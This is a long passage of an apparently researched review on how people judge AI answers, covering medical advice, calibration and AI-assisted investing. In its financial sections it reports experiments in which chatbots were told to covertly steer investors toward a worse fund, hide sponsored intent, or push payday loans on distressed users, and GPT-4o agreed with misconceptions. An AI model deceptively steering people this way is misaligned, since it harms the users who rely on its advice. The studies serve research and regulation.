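An aid that makes people doubt everything will lead them to accept fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. The table therefore reports both d′ (sensitivity), which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, and c, which is more negative when people accept answers more readily. Some of the rates are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

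| Study | What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Answer only | 67% | 78% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| | Explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| | Links | 73% | 68% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| | Explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 0.10 | −0.79 |
| Si and colleagues | Explanation | 87% | 65% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| | Passages | 79% | 46% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
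| | Explanation and passages | 87% | 57% | 0.95 | −0.65 |
| | Arguments for and against | 73% | 44% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| Irons and colleagues | Whole article | 91% | 26% | 1.97 | −0.35 |
| | Passages | 84% | 19% | 1.87 | −0.07 |
| | Explanation | 98% | 60% | 1.83 | −1.16 |

The values of d′ depend heavily on the task, so only comparisons within a study mean much. (In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who saw passages or two-sided arguments never saw GPT-3.5's verdict, so "accepted" means that they reached the same one.)

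Explanations mostly changed how readily people accepted answers. In the trial by Irons and colleagues, d′ was almost the same in all three groups, while c differed by more than one standard deviation between explanations and passages. The arguments for and against had nearly the same d′ as the one-sided explanation, so they seem to have made people more cautious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But with only 16 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The similar d′ values fit the small and uncertain differences that Palod and colleagues found with exam problems.

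Links are the clearest exception, raising d′ by about 0.5 when people had no explanation and by about 0.3 when they had one, while barely changing c. They are the only aid in the table that reduced acceptance of wrong answers and raised acceptance of right ones. Adding passages to GPT-3.5's explanation reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 65% to 57% and left acceptance of right ones at 87%, but that reduction could be due to chance. The result for links comes from only one experiment with good sources, and Kim and colleagues warn that bad sources could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

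General caution is still useful if something prompts it when an answer is wrong. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, people used 63% of verdicts with a high certainty score and 47% of those with a low one. The researchers had balanced the scores across right and wrong verdicts, so this caution couldn't help anyone. If low scores had gone mostly to wrong verdicts, the same caution would have improved people's decisions without any extra skill.

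Which aid is best also depends on how often the model is right. If the model in the trial by Irons and colleagues had been right 90% of the time and people had judged its answers the same way, those given explanations would have been the most accurate, at about 92%, but would have caught the fewest errors.

### Whether expertise protects

Experts might use sources better than lay readers, since they can tell whether a passage supports a conclusion. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 exam-style questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system built on the 2025 model Llama 4 Scout, together with the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answer.

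The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. They were only moderately selective about following CORA, switching to its answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and keeping their own 65% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. The paper's counts imply that CORA was right in about 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have done better by always following it.

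The cited passages strongly affected, or were at least strongly associated with, how physicians responded to CORA's errors. Physicians who started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they judged that no passage supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 cases (35%) when they thought at least one did.

Those groups are small, but the gap is too large to be mainly chance. Its cause is less certain. The researchers didn't plant the errors or alter the citations, so they couldn't compare the same wrong answer with and without a convincing passage. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and a physician who had begun to doubt her own answer may have rated them more generously.

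Relying on the passages was reasonable on average. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought a passage supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% when they didn't. Passages were misleading when they covered the right disease or drug but didn't contain the fact needed to settle the question. Physicians accepted such passages as support in almost half of the cases in which they had been right and CORA wrong, even though the relevant sentences were highlighted and their task was to judge whether the passages supported the answer.

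Expertise did protect the physicians in another way, because they had already reached their own answer before they saw CORA's. Their answer was right about 70% of the time, so they often put up some resistance when CORA was wrong. The knee patient usually has no answer of her own. If a chatbot quotes a guideline about torn menisci, she can see that it concerns her injury, but she would need much of a surgeon's knowledge to see that it was written for patients unlike her.

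## How confident people become after AI help

A patient who can't tell whether an answer is right can still protect herself if she is well calibrated, meaning that her confidence matches how often she is right. Suppose the knee patient answers ten questions about her injury, says she is 80% sure of each answer, and gets six right. She is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If she answers ten more at 60% confidence and gets eight right, she is underconfident by 20 points on those. Over all 20 answers, the two errors cancel out, because her average confidence is 70% and she got 14 right. To avoid this, researchers use the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. Hers is 20 points.

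People can be well calibrated without being able to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, so researchers measure that ability separately, using the AUC ("area under the curve"). The AUC is the probability that a person is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

What people are confident about also matters. The patient could follow bad advice if she is too sure that the chatbot is right about her knee. She could also become too sure that she can now judge a scan report without it, and stop asking anyone.

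### Confidence in the AI's answers

A language model gives each possible answer a probability, which users don't usually see. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used these probabilities as the model's confidence and compared them with people's confidence in the model's answers. In the first experiments, 122 Americans read AI answers with ordinary explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

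The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People's estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60. That corresponds to a d′ of 0.3 to 0.4, which is about how well users in the Oxford trial filtered a chatbot's suggestions. The probabilities therefore contained information about the models' errors that people couldn't get from the explanations.

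People also overestimated how often the models answered the exam questions correctly. But Steyvers and colleagues had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Anyone who expected a chatbot to do as well as it usually does would have looked overconfident. The experiment is better evidence that people can't tell which answers are wrong than that they trust chatbots too much in daily use.

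Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. In a second set of experiments, 179 people saw long explanations, short ones, or just the answer with a statement of how sure the model was, which had a median length of nine words. The average AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the uncertainty statements.

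### When people recognise bad medical advice

People can find inaccurate medical advice convincing. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar and colleagues (2024) had people rate answers from doctors and high- and low-accuracy answers from AI. On average, people rated the low-accuracy AI answers slightly, but not significantly, higher than the doctors' answers for validity, trustworthiness and completeness. The high-accuracy AI answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' on most measures, so accuracy may have made some difference.

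Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) seem to overstate this finding in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*. They describe what appears to be the same study as showing that patients often trust AI recommendations more than doctors' even when the AI is demonstrably wrong. They also point out that people may follow advice from a tool they consider untrustworthy, so ratings like these don't show what patients would do.

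People were much better at recognising bad advice in the survey reported in *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026). In August 2025, 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, judged 15 chatbot replies about five common health problems. For each problem, the AI tool Genspark had written two right replies and one wrong one. The table shows how often people agreed that the advice was accurate, with the two right replies averaged.

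| Health problem | Right advice judged accurate | Wrong advice judged accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 83% | 27% |
| Headache with disturbed vision | 75% | 36% |
| Rash | 76% | 22% |
| Child with a high fever | 68% | 17% |
| Heartburn | 74% | 11% |

Overall, people accepted 75% of the right advice and 23% of the wrong advice, which gives a d′ of about 1.4. This is more than twice that of any group in Palod and colleagues' experiment. People did not generally lean towards accepting advice, and they said they were unlikely to follow the wrong advice about rashes, heartburn and fever.

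People may have succeeded partly because they know something about heartburn and feverish children, and can notice advice that conflicts with it. Some of the wrong replies were also crude, such as one that told the user to ignore heartburn because it is never dangerous. The wrong reply that most people accepted was more plausible. It blamed the headache on eye strain or dehydration and recommended rest and water.

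The design probably also made errors easier to spot, because everyone saw all three replies about each problem. Someone who had just read that chest pain might be a heart attack had a reason to doubt a more reassuring reply. Denecke and Gabarron also judged the accuracy of the advice themselves, without having a clinician check it. Still, the result counts against the idea that lay users believe whatever a chatbot writes. They can reject some bad advice about familiar problems, though they would probably miss a subtler error about a torn meniscus.

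Some patients believe that AI helps them judge their symptoms more realistically. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang (2026) interviewed 48 Chinese adults who had used AI for health questions and surveyed another 546. Interviewees described using AI to decide how serious a symptom was, prepare questions for a doctor, and understand the diagnosis afterwards. Survey respondents who rated the AI's explanations more highly also scored higher on "calibrated illness appraisal".

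That score reflects how strongly people agreed with statements such as that AI helped them judge severity more reasonably. Ding and Wang didn't compare those judgments with a diagnosis, so the score doesn't measure calibration in the sense used here. People who felt that AI had confirmed or clarified a doctor's diagnosis also tended to trust doctors more. This suggests that patients can trust AI without trusting doctors less, although a single survey can't establish cause, and some people may give everything generous ratings.

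### Mistaking an explanation for one's own knowledge

People often think they understand how things work until they have to explain them. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and locks, write a detailed, step-by-step explanation of how some of them worked, and then rate their understanding again. The ratings fell because trying to explain the devices had exposed gaps in people's understanding. Ratings fell much less or not at all for knowledge of facts or procedures, such as how to cook a dish.

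AI explanations could easily add to this illusion, since following an explanation takes less effort than producing one. The knee patient could test herself by closing the chat and writing down why a torn meniscus might hurt and what surgery would change. This would reveal gaps in her understanding, but not errors in the explanation.

Looking things up may also change what people think they could do unaided. *Interactivity and Illusions of Ability*, a University of Washington dissertation (Croom, 2025), describes the research on internet searches. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) found that people who had searched the internet for answers rated themselves better able to answer other questions without it. Hamilton and Yao (2018) and Ward (2021) replicated the result. But Eliseev and Marsh (2023) objected that searching differs from not searching in several ways at once, including the time and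 effort people spend and how often they see the same material. Any of these might raise their confidence.

Croom tried to isolate one such feature, the back-and-forth of a conversation. In the first of three experiments, 264 accounting students answered questions about two companies' earnings reports. One group typed questions to a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, another saw the same information as a fixed page of AI answers, and a third had no AI. The students then rated how well they could answer questions about another company's report without help, and took a quiz on the two companies.

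| Help with the reports | Self-rated unaided ability (1 to 11) | Quiz score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.11 | 4.62 |
| Fixed page of AI answers | 6.22 | 6.65 |
| Conversation with the AI | 6.69 | 6.05 |

The fixed page raised students' quiz scores by two points but did not make them clearly more confident in their own ability. Students who chatted with the AI were more confident than those who read the fixed page, but had learned slightly less. Croom argues that people who steer a conversation lose track of which work was theirs and credit themselves with the AI's ability.

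The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. The difference in self-ratings between the chat and the fixed page was statistically significant only in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A second experiment, in which everyone asked questions but the chatbot was more or less conversational, found a similar difference that narrowly missed significance even in a one-tailed test. In the third, 389 people with investing experience used the AI for hard or easy questions. Self-ratings were again about half a point higher with the chat for hard questions, which could be chance, but lower with the chat for easy ones.

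Three similar results on fairly demanding questions are more convincing than one. But none of the experiments tested how well participants could analyse another report without help, so they can't show how accurate the participants' self-ratings were. The model was also old and tightly limited in what it could discuss.

### Estimating one's own score

Law school admission questions allow a more direct test, because researchers can compare people's estimates with their actual scores. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 Americans 20 of these logic questions and required them to consult GPT-4o on each one. Their study, *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, later appeared in a journal as *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*. On average, the participants got 13.0 questions right but thought they had got 16.5 right. An earlier group of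 3,543 people had averaged 9.5 on the same questions without AI, so GPT-4o probably helped considerably.

This doesn't show that AI caused the overestimation, because people without AI overestimated by about as much in a second experiment. Fernandes and colleagues recruited one group to use AI and another to work without it, and promised both a small bonus for an accurate estimate. Those with AI got 13.3 questions right and guessed 17.1, while those without it got 9.7 right and guessed 13.6. AI raised scores and estimates by about the same amount, so the overestimation stayed at almost four questions. Confidence in individual answers also separated right from wrong about equally well in both groups, with an AUC of 0.62 with AI and 0.61 without it. The headline of Aalto University's news item about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, therefore claims more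 than the second experiment supports.

Participants may have overestimated their scores with AI mostly because they overrated GPT-4o. After the first experiment, they thought it would have got nearly 18 questions right by itself, but it averaged 13.7 when the researchers tested it. Many were in effect estimating its score instead of their own, since 59% described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. With a model that got 17 right, the same estimates would have been about correct, even though participants would have been no better at judging themselves.

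Weak performers usually overestimate themselves more than strong ones do, a pattern called the Dunning–Kruger effect. In a statistical model of their data, Fernandes and colleagues found this effect among people without AI but not among those with it. Many people with AI may have submitted the same system's answers, which would reduce the influence of their own skill on both their scores and how accurately they judged those scores.

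Participants didn't think they had become better at logic. Both before starting and afterwards, they estimated that they could solve 11.6 of the 20 questions without AI. This conflicts somewhat with the finding about accounting students, although people who have already given one estimate may be reluctant to change it. For now, there is better evidence that people overrate the AI's answers than that they mistake its ability for their own.

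### Whether knowing about AI helps

In both logic experiments, people who said they knew more about the technical side of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlations were about 0.2, so self-reported knowledge accounted for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Self-reported knowledge also had almost no relation to how many questions people got right. People who overrate their test performance may also overrate their knowledge of AI, in which case actual knowledge did not cause the overestimation.

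Measuring knowledge with a quiz gave a different result. Before testing warnings about AI health information, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) asked 500 Americans two questions about language models. Among those who saw only a standard disclaimer, the people who knew least trusted AI the most and were the most confident that they could decide when to use it. Actual knowledge may therefore make people more careful in a way that being thought knowledgeable, even by oneself, doesn't. Two questions are a very short test, though. Neither study taught anyone about AI, so we don't know whether training would improve calibration.

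### Disclaimers, warnings and expressions of doubt

The usual warning at the bottom of a chatbot window, that AI can make mistakes, could correct a user's general view of the chatbot. But it applies equally to every answer, so it can't help her decide which ones to doubt.

In the survey by Denecke and Gabarron, disclaimers weren't consistently related to whether people would seek a second opinion. Nearly nine in ten said they would after wrong advice about heartburn, which came with a disclaimer, but nearly as many said so after wrong advice about a rash, which had none. The advice itself seems to have mattered more. However, disclaimers, tone and accuracy didn't vary independently, so the survey can't isolate the effect of a disclaimer.

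Tentative wording made little difference there either. People rated the tentative replies about as confident-sounding as the confident ones (5.0 and 4.9 out of 7), but they rated the right replies as more confident-sounding than the wrong ones (5.4 compared with 4.0). Their impression of the tone may have depended on whether they believed the advice, and a "probably" in the middle of a sentence may be too weak to change that.

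More detailed warnings do reduce trust. Zhou and colleagues showed some participants a series of cards, each describing a risk of language models and giving an example conversation. Average trust in AI for health information was 2.73 out of 5 among those who saw cards, compared with 3.13 among those who saw only the standard disclaimer. Cards about health risks reduced trust more than cards about general ones. Adding an explanation of how the risks arise had no clear effect. People who saw cards also had a weaker preference for AI over a web search for medical questions, but not for emotional companionship.

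Zhou and colleagues expected the cards to make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI, but that confidence stayed about the same (3.85 with cards and 3.97 without). Many participants wrote that they should verify important information but rarely said what they would check or how. It isn't obvious that confidence should have risen, since someone who learns about unfamiliar risks may have good reason to feel less sure. More importantly, the study never measured whether people relied on right answers and rejected wrong ones, so we can't tell whether the cards made people better calibrated or only more cautious.

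Paying people for accurate estimates didn't noticeably help in the logic experiments, though the bonus was only 50 pence. AI users overestimated their scores by 3.8 questions when they expected a bonus and by 3.5 in the earlier experiment without one. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested two other remedies on 704 people: feedback about their own thinking and rewards for effort. According to the paper's title, the feedback made people hand less of their thinking to the AI. But neither remedy clearly changed how well people predicted their scores on a six-question final test, or how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

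In that experiment, people underestimated their scores in every condition, by 0.93 questions without AI and by 0.53 to 0.68 in the four groups with it. The differences between conditions could be due to chance. Using AI therefore does not always make people overconfident, and a warning that lowered everyone's confidence would have made these people's estimates less accurate.

The most promising remedy is for the model to express doubt about the answers most likely to be wrong. In their second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure of an answer. People's confidence closely followed this wording, whether or not it matched the model's internal probability. To simulate a chatbot that reports its confidence accurately, the researchers then looked only at cases where the two matched. In those cases, people's calibration error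 was much smaller than with ordinary explanations, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

This is the only remedy here that measurably improved calibration, although nobody in the experiment used a chatbot that worked this way throughout. It also depends on the model's probabilities being informative. If a model assigns a high probability to a wrong answer, stating that confidence will make the error more convincing. The labels in the experiment by Warren, Eser and colleagues had a similar effect, raising people's ratings of both right and wrong answers.

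Better calibration still didn't help people answer more exam questions correctly. They usually had no better answer of their own. When they chose a different answer from the model in the multiple-choice experiments, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. But a patient who reads "I am not sure" can at least take the question to her surgeon.

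## When a financial chatbot has an interest in the choice

A bank that offers customers a chatbot may earn more when they choose certain funds. General-purpose chatbots are acquiring commercial interests too. As Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) note in *Just Ask for a Table*, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. A saver who asks a chatbot about funds may therefore have to watch for steering as well as mistakes.

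Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested how much such steering matters. In an online experiment in April and May 2026, 2,300 people acting as investors chose between two funds, one of which was always better for the amount they had invested.

### Two funds and a short calculation

Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods, with 400 units worth £1. Investors chose a single amount to invest in every period, and the rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same fictitious share index. Fund A charged 2 units for each purchase and 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units and 3%.

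Someone who invests 45 units in fund A has 43 left after the purchase fee and keeps 91% of that, or 39.13 units. In fund B she has 39 left and keeps 97%, or 37.83, so A is better. For someone who invests 100, A leaves 98 × 0.91 = 89.18 units and B leaves 94 × 0.97 = 91.18, so B is better. Market returns would multiply both figures by the same amount, so they don't change which fund is better. The two funds are equal at an investment of about 66.7 units, the value of x that solves (x − 2) × 0.91 = (x − 6) × 0.97.

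An even easier way for an investor to compare the funds is to turn the purchase fee into a percentage of her investment and add the other fee. At 45 units, A costs 4.4% + 9% = 13.4% and B costs 13.3% + 3% = 16.3%. At 100 units, A costs 11% and B costs 9%. With these fees, an investor who uses this shortcut will always choose the right fund. Unlike the knee patient, she could check the advice herself in a minute.

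But participants had little reason to check carefully. At the experiment's average returns, choosing the wrong fund cost about 6 pence in total for someone who invested 100 units and about 4 pence for someone who invested 45. People choosing a real pension fund have far more at stake and might check more carefully.

### How far advice moved people

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund, and they seem to have relied more on a rule of thumb than on calculation. Most chose B, which has the lower percentage fee, however much they had invested. Investors were right 87.7% of the time when B was better, but only 28.1% when A was. About 60% had invested enough for B to be better, so the group would have done nearly as well if everyone had chosen B.

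Other investors had to consult an adviser before choosing. In two groups, the adviser was a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025. The chatbot had access to the fees and the amount invested. For each investor, the researchers picked a fund at random and told the chatbot to steer the investor subtly towards it without revealing the instruction. Human advisers instead received £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they had to promote.

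The table shows how often investors chose the better fund. It also gives their sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) towards the recommendations, calculated from those rates.

| Adviser | Better fund promoted | Worse fund promoted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 63.7% | 0.70 | 0 |
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 0.73 | −0.77 |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% | 0.90 | −0.83 |
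| Human without financial training | 80.1% | 48.8% | 0.82 | −0.44 |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% | 0.63 | −0.61 |

The chatbot gave bad advice even though it could do the calculation. When Greubel and colleagues neutrally asked the same model which fund was better for each of 1,000 randomly drawn amounts, it answered correctly 99% of the time.

### The same persuasion helped and harmed

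Honest advice from the chatbot raised the share of right choices from 63.7% to 87.2%, but when the chatbot recommended the worse fund, 65.6% of investors followed that advice too. If the researchers had tested only honest advice, they might have concluded that the chatbot had taught people to compare fees.

Talking to the chatbot made people much more willing to accept a recommendation but hardly any better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, as measured by d′. For a baseline, suppose someone had secretly tossed a coin to "recommend" a fund to each investor who had no adviser. Those investors' choices would have matched 63.7% of the right recommendations and 36.3% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 0.70. With the chatbot, d′ was 0.73. Honest advice therefore improved people's choices because they deferred to it, and the improvement is no evidence that they checked it.

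Honest advice helped most where people's rule of thumb failed. Among investors for whom A was better, the share who chose A rose from 28.1% without advice to 74.4% when the chatbot promoted it. When the chatbot promoted A to investors for whom B was better, the share who chose B fell from 87.7% to 48.4%.

Greubel and colleagues infer that even people who choose well on their own are vulnerable, and question whether financial literacy is enough to protect them. But many who chose B may simply have liked its low percentage fee, so we can't learn much from the result about investors who had done the calculation. Literacy did seem to help a little. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of people who resisted rose by about five percentage points with each extra right answer on a four-question finance quiz.

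Asking for the calculation might have exposed the bad advice. But the researchers had told the chatbot to calculate only when an investor explicitly asked for something simple, and to refuse requests for all possible payouts. They had a model record whether each chat contained a relevant calculation but don't report how many did, so we don't know whether anyone asked for this one. Investors most often sent one message, and few sent more than three, which left little room to question the advice.

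The experiment also doesn't show whether misled investors felt less sure of their choice. Greubel and colleagues asked people how confident they were that they had chosen the better fund, but the paper reports only average "decision satisfaction" and doesn't separate good advice from bad. Average satisfaction was 3.57 out of 5 with either chatbot and 3.49 without advice. Investors did rate the chatbot's advice lower when it promoted the worse fund (3.75, compared with 4.08 for the better one). A bank could detect a difference that small in its average ratings, but an individual customer could hardly use it to recognise bad advice.

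### Comparison with paid human advisers

Human advisers without financial training moved people less than the chatbots did. The share of right choices differed by 31 percentage points depending on which fund the advisers promoted, compared with 53 to 55 points for the chatbots. This may be partly because the advisers had to understand the fees before they could argue about them. Some may also have preferred to give honest advice and lose the bonus, which the chatbots' instructions did not allow.

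Professional advisers came much closer to the chatbots, with a difference of 44 points. Only 200 investors talked to one, and Greubel and colleagues treat this part of the experiment as exploratory. When professionals promoted the worse fund, 38.4% of investors still chose the better one, compared with 34.8% for the two chatbots combined, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The chatbots' advantage in promoting the better fund was only borderline significant. So the experiment doesn't establish that AI persuades better than professionals. But chatbots would matter even if they were only equally persuasive, because a bank can give one to every customer at little cost.

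It is less clear why the chatbots beat the untrained advisers. GPT-5 mini rated the chatbots' side of the conversations as more persuasive than the humans' (6.2 out of 9, compared with 4.7), and these ratings statistically accounted for much of the difference in success. A model isn't an ideal judge of its own advice, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results. People may also have trusted the advice more because it came from an AI.

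### Chatbots that correct misconceptions

Persuasion can do good when it targets a false belief. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) asked American full-time workers how strongly they agreed with ten common financial misconceptions, for example about predicting markets from past performance. Each participant then discussed their most strongly held misconception with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The researchers had given the model finance professors' reasons against that belief.

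Participants' agreement with a false claim, measured from −100 to 100, fell by about 30 points more than their agreement with a neutral statement they had also discussed. The effect was still there ten days later. On average, though, agreement moved only towards zero, so participants became less sure of the claim but did not clearly reject it.

In a second experiment, the chatbot's effect depended on its instructions. When Ross and colleagues told GPT-4o to change people's minds, agreement with the misconception fell by 49 points more than it did among people who spent the time on another task. When they told it only to discuss the belief, average agreement didn't clearly change, and 27.6% of people became noticeably more convinced of the misconception, compared with 10.8% of those who did the other task and about 20% of those who wrote down their own reasons for the belief. GPT-4o may have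 encouraged some of the people it talked to, because it tended to agree with several of the misconceptions when the researchers asked it directly.

The 49-point figure may be too high. Ross and colleagues required participants to stay on topic only in the group with the persuasive chatbot, and excluded 24% of that group, compared with 1% to 5% of the others. People who were bored or unconvinced may have been more likely to go off topic. The study also measured what people said they believed, not what they did with their money.

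It is unclear how much participants learned from the arguments. Those who considered themselves less financially sophisticated found the chatbot more credible and changed their minds more. In a third experiment, arguments far above a participant's level worked about as well as arguments at that level, while simpler ones worked less well. This looks at least partly like deference to an apparent expert. A stronger test would have had the same chatbot also defend some misconceptions, as Greubel and colleagues had theirs defend the worse fund. If participants had moved just as far towards the misconceptions, their ability to judge the arguments would explain little of why the corrections worked.

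### Investors who look for confirmation

The bias can also come from the investor. In *The Double-Edged Mind*, Damm, Bauer and colleagues gave 374 people a chatbot, a search engine or no extra source of information while they made investment decisions. Participants first chose between cash, an ordinary exchange-traded fund (a fund whose shares trade like a company's) and a similar fund that selects companies on environmental and social grounds. They saw only the investments' names at that stage, but could then revisit the choice with whatever help they had. *Implications of LLM Use in Casual Investment Research* (LeCompte, 2026) reports that the chatbot was Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, and that participants didn't know which model they were using.

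People with the chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and stay invested than people in either other group. They also seemed to find investing easier and to be more confident in their choices. This may help savers who avoid shares only because the subject intimidates them. But higher participation and confidence don't show that people chose better, because the right choice between cash and shares depends on how much risk a person can accept.

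The same experiment gave participants particular beliefs about investing, and access to the chatbot helped them confirm and strengthen those beliefs. Damm and colleagues stress that this can happen even when the chatbot is unbiased, because people can ask it to support what they want to believe. Someone who types "why are green funds a good investment?" will probably get a list of reasons. A search engine can return one-sided results too, but a chatbot can turn them into a coherent argument and answer the person's doubts one by one.

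Ross and colleagues' results suggest that instructing the chatbot to challenge mistaken beliefs could help. But whoever writes that instruction decides which beliefs count as mistaken. A bank could have its chatbot present customers' preference for cheap funds as a misconception, and customers would have trouble telling this from honest correction.

### Disclosure

In the fund experiment, investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on their choice. Greubel and colleagues expected this knowledge to weaken the chatbot's influence, but found no significant difference. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, these investors chose the better one 35.2% of the time, compared with 34.4% for those using the neutral chatbot. The margin of error is about eight points either way, so the experiment rules out a large benefit from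 disclosing the bonus, but not a modest one.

The disclosure left out which fund would earn the bank its bonus, the most useful fact for investors. An investor who knows only that her adviser has an interest can't tell whether to discount the advice or follow it. "We earn more if you choose fund A" would give her a specific reason to check A's fees, although Greubel and colleagues didn't test such a statement.

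Results for more specific labels in shopping are only slightly more encouraging. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book using a search engine or one of five chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored". People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with the search engine, which ranked those books near the top, and 61.2% of the time when a chatbot actively promoted them. With a warning and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, the figure was 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. There was no clear difference between the search engine and a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, so the increase came from persuasion, not the chat format.

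Choosing a sponsored book wasn't necessarily a mistake, though, because the researchers had picked the books at random and a reader may see the label and still want the book. The experiment shows that labels don't remove a chatbot's influence, but it can't show how well they protect people from bad products.

Without a label, few people noticed the influence. Only 22.3% of those whose chatbot openly promoted books reported any bias. When Salvi and colleagues told the models to conceal their intent, that share fell to 14.6%, and people still chose sponsored books 40.7% of the time.

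A model's explanation may not reveal a conflict of interest either. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) found that models can openly cite a chief executive's bonus as a business reason for a recommendation, rather than treat it as an interest to set aside. A reader who sees the bonus among the reasons may think it is part of an objective analysis.

### Second opinions and better questions

In the fund experiment, a second opinion would have worked far better than disclosure. An investor who told an uninstructed copy of GPT-5 mini the fees and the amount she was investing would almost certainly have got the right answer. She would have had to think of asking and to include the amount, but not to understand the calculation. If the two chatbots disagreed, she would also have a reason to ask each for its figures.

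This is still deference, now to a second source, and it works only if that source has no stake in the same fund. Models can also share weaknesses. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) had GPT-4o and three GPT-5.4 models recommend investments for 1,000 invented clients. None of the models had a product to sell, yet most based their recommendations largely on how much risk clients said they could tolerate and gave little weight to facts such as income. The full GPT-5.4 model took more of each client's situation into account. Two models that agree on a portfolio may therefore have oversimplified in the same way.

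People can also make it harder for a chatbot to steer them by changing what they ask. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), most of 23 models given a mild instruction to favour sponsors recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Maier and colleagues repeated the test with ten open-weight models, which recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table and then for the cheapest acceptable flight, the rate fell to 1.0%. For two older OpenAI models, it fell from 53.0% to zero.

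That request specified what the model should optimise, as well as asking for a table. This is easy with flights, where the prices are visible. The fund investor would need to ask how much of her money would be left in each fund after all fees. Nobody tested that question on the chatbot that steered people towards the worse fund, but its answer would at least have contained numbers she could check.

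Comparison helps less when every option is harmful. In another of Maier and colleagues' tests, the models had instructions to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest, and the user described being in financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted these loans in all 200 conversations, and the open-weight models did so in 95.8% of theirs. A table of payday lenders might help this user find the cheapest one, but she needs advice not to borrow from any of them.

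### Duties on providers

Since customers often can't detect steering, the law can instead restrict what firms' chatbots recommend. Greubel and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act generally requires firms to tell people when they are dealing with AI, but not whose interests it serves. But under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, a firm whose chatbot recommends a particular fund based on a customer's circumstances generally has to act in her best interests, just as it would with a human adviser. Recommending only a provider may not count as investment advice, however, so this duty might not apply.

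In the United States, brokers can't satisfy their duty to retail customers by disclosure alone. The Securities and Exchange Commission has said that recommending the more expensive of two otherwise equal products isn't in the customer's best interest. The fund experiment closely matches that case, since its two funds differed only in fees.

Greubel and colleagues propose an additional rule that if two products offer the same benefits and one never pays more than the other, a firm shouldn't recommend the inferior one unless it records a reason specific to the customer. They also want regulators to clarify that programming a chatbot to favour a product is subject to limits like those MiFID II places on staff incentives.

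Regulators could enforce such a rule more easily than customers could protect themselves. A customer sees one conversation, in which a recommendation for fund A may look reasonable. An auditor could ask the bank's chatbot 1,000 times with randomly drawn amounts, as the researchers did with the neutral version, and would notice if it recommended A every time. The auditor would need to test the chatbot that customers use, including the bank's instructions, because the underlying model might pass without them.

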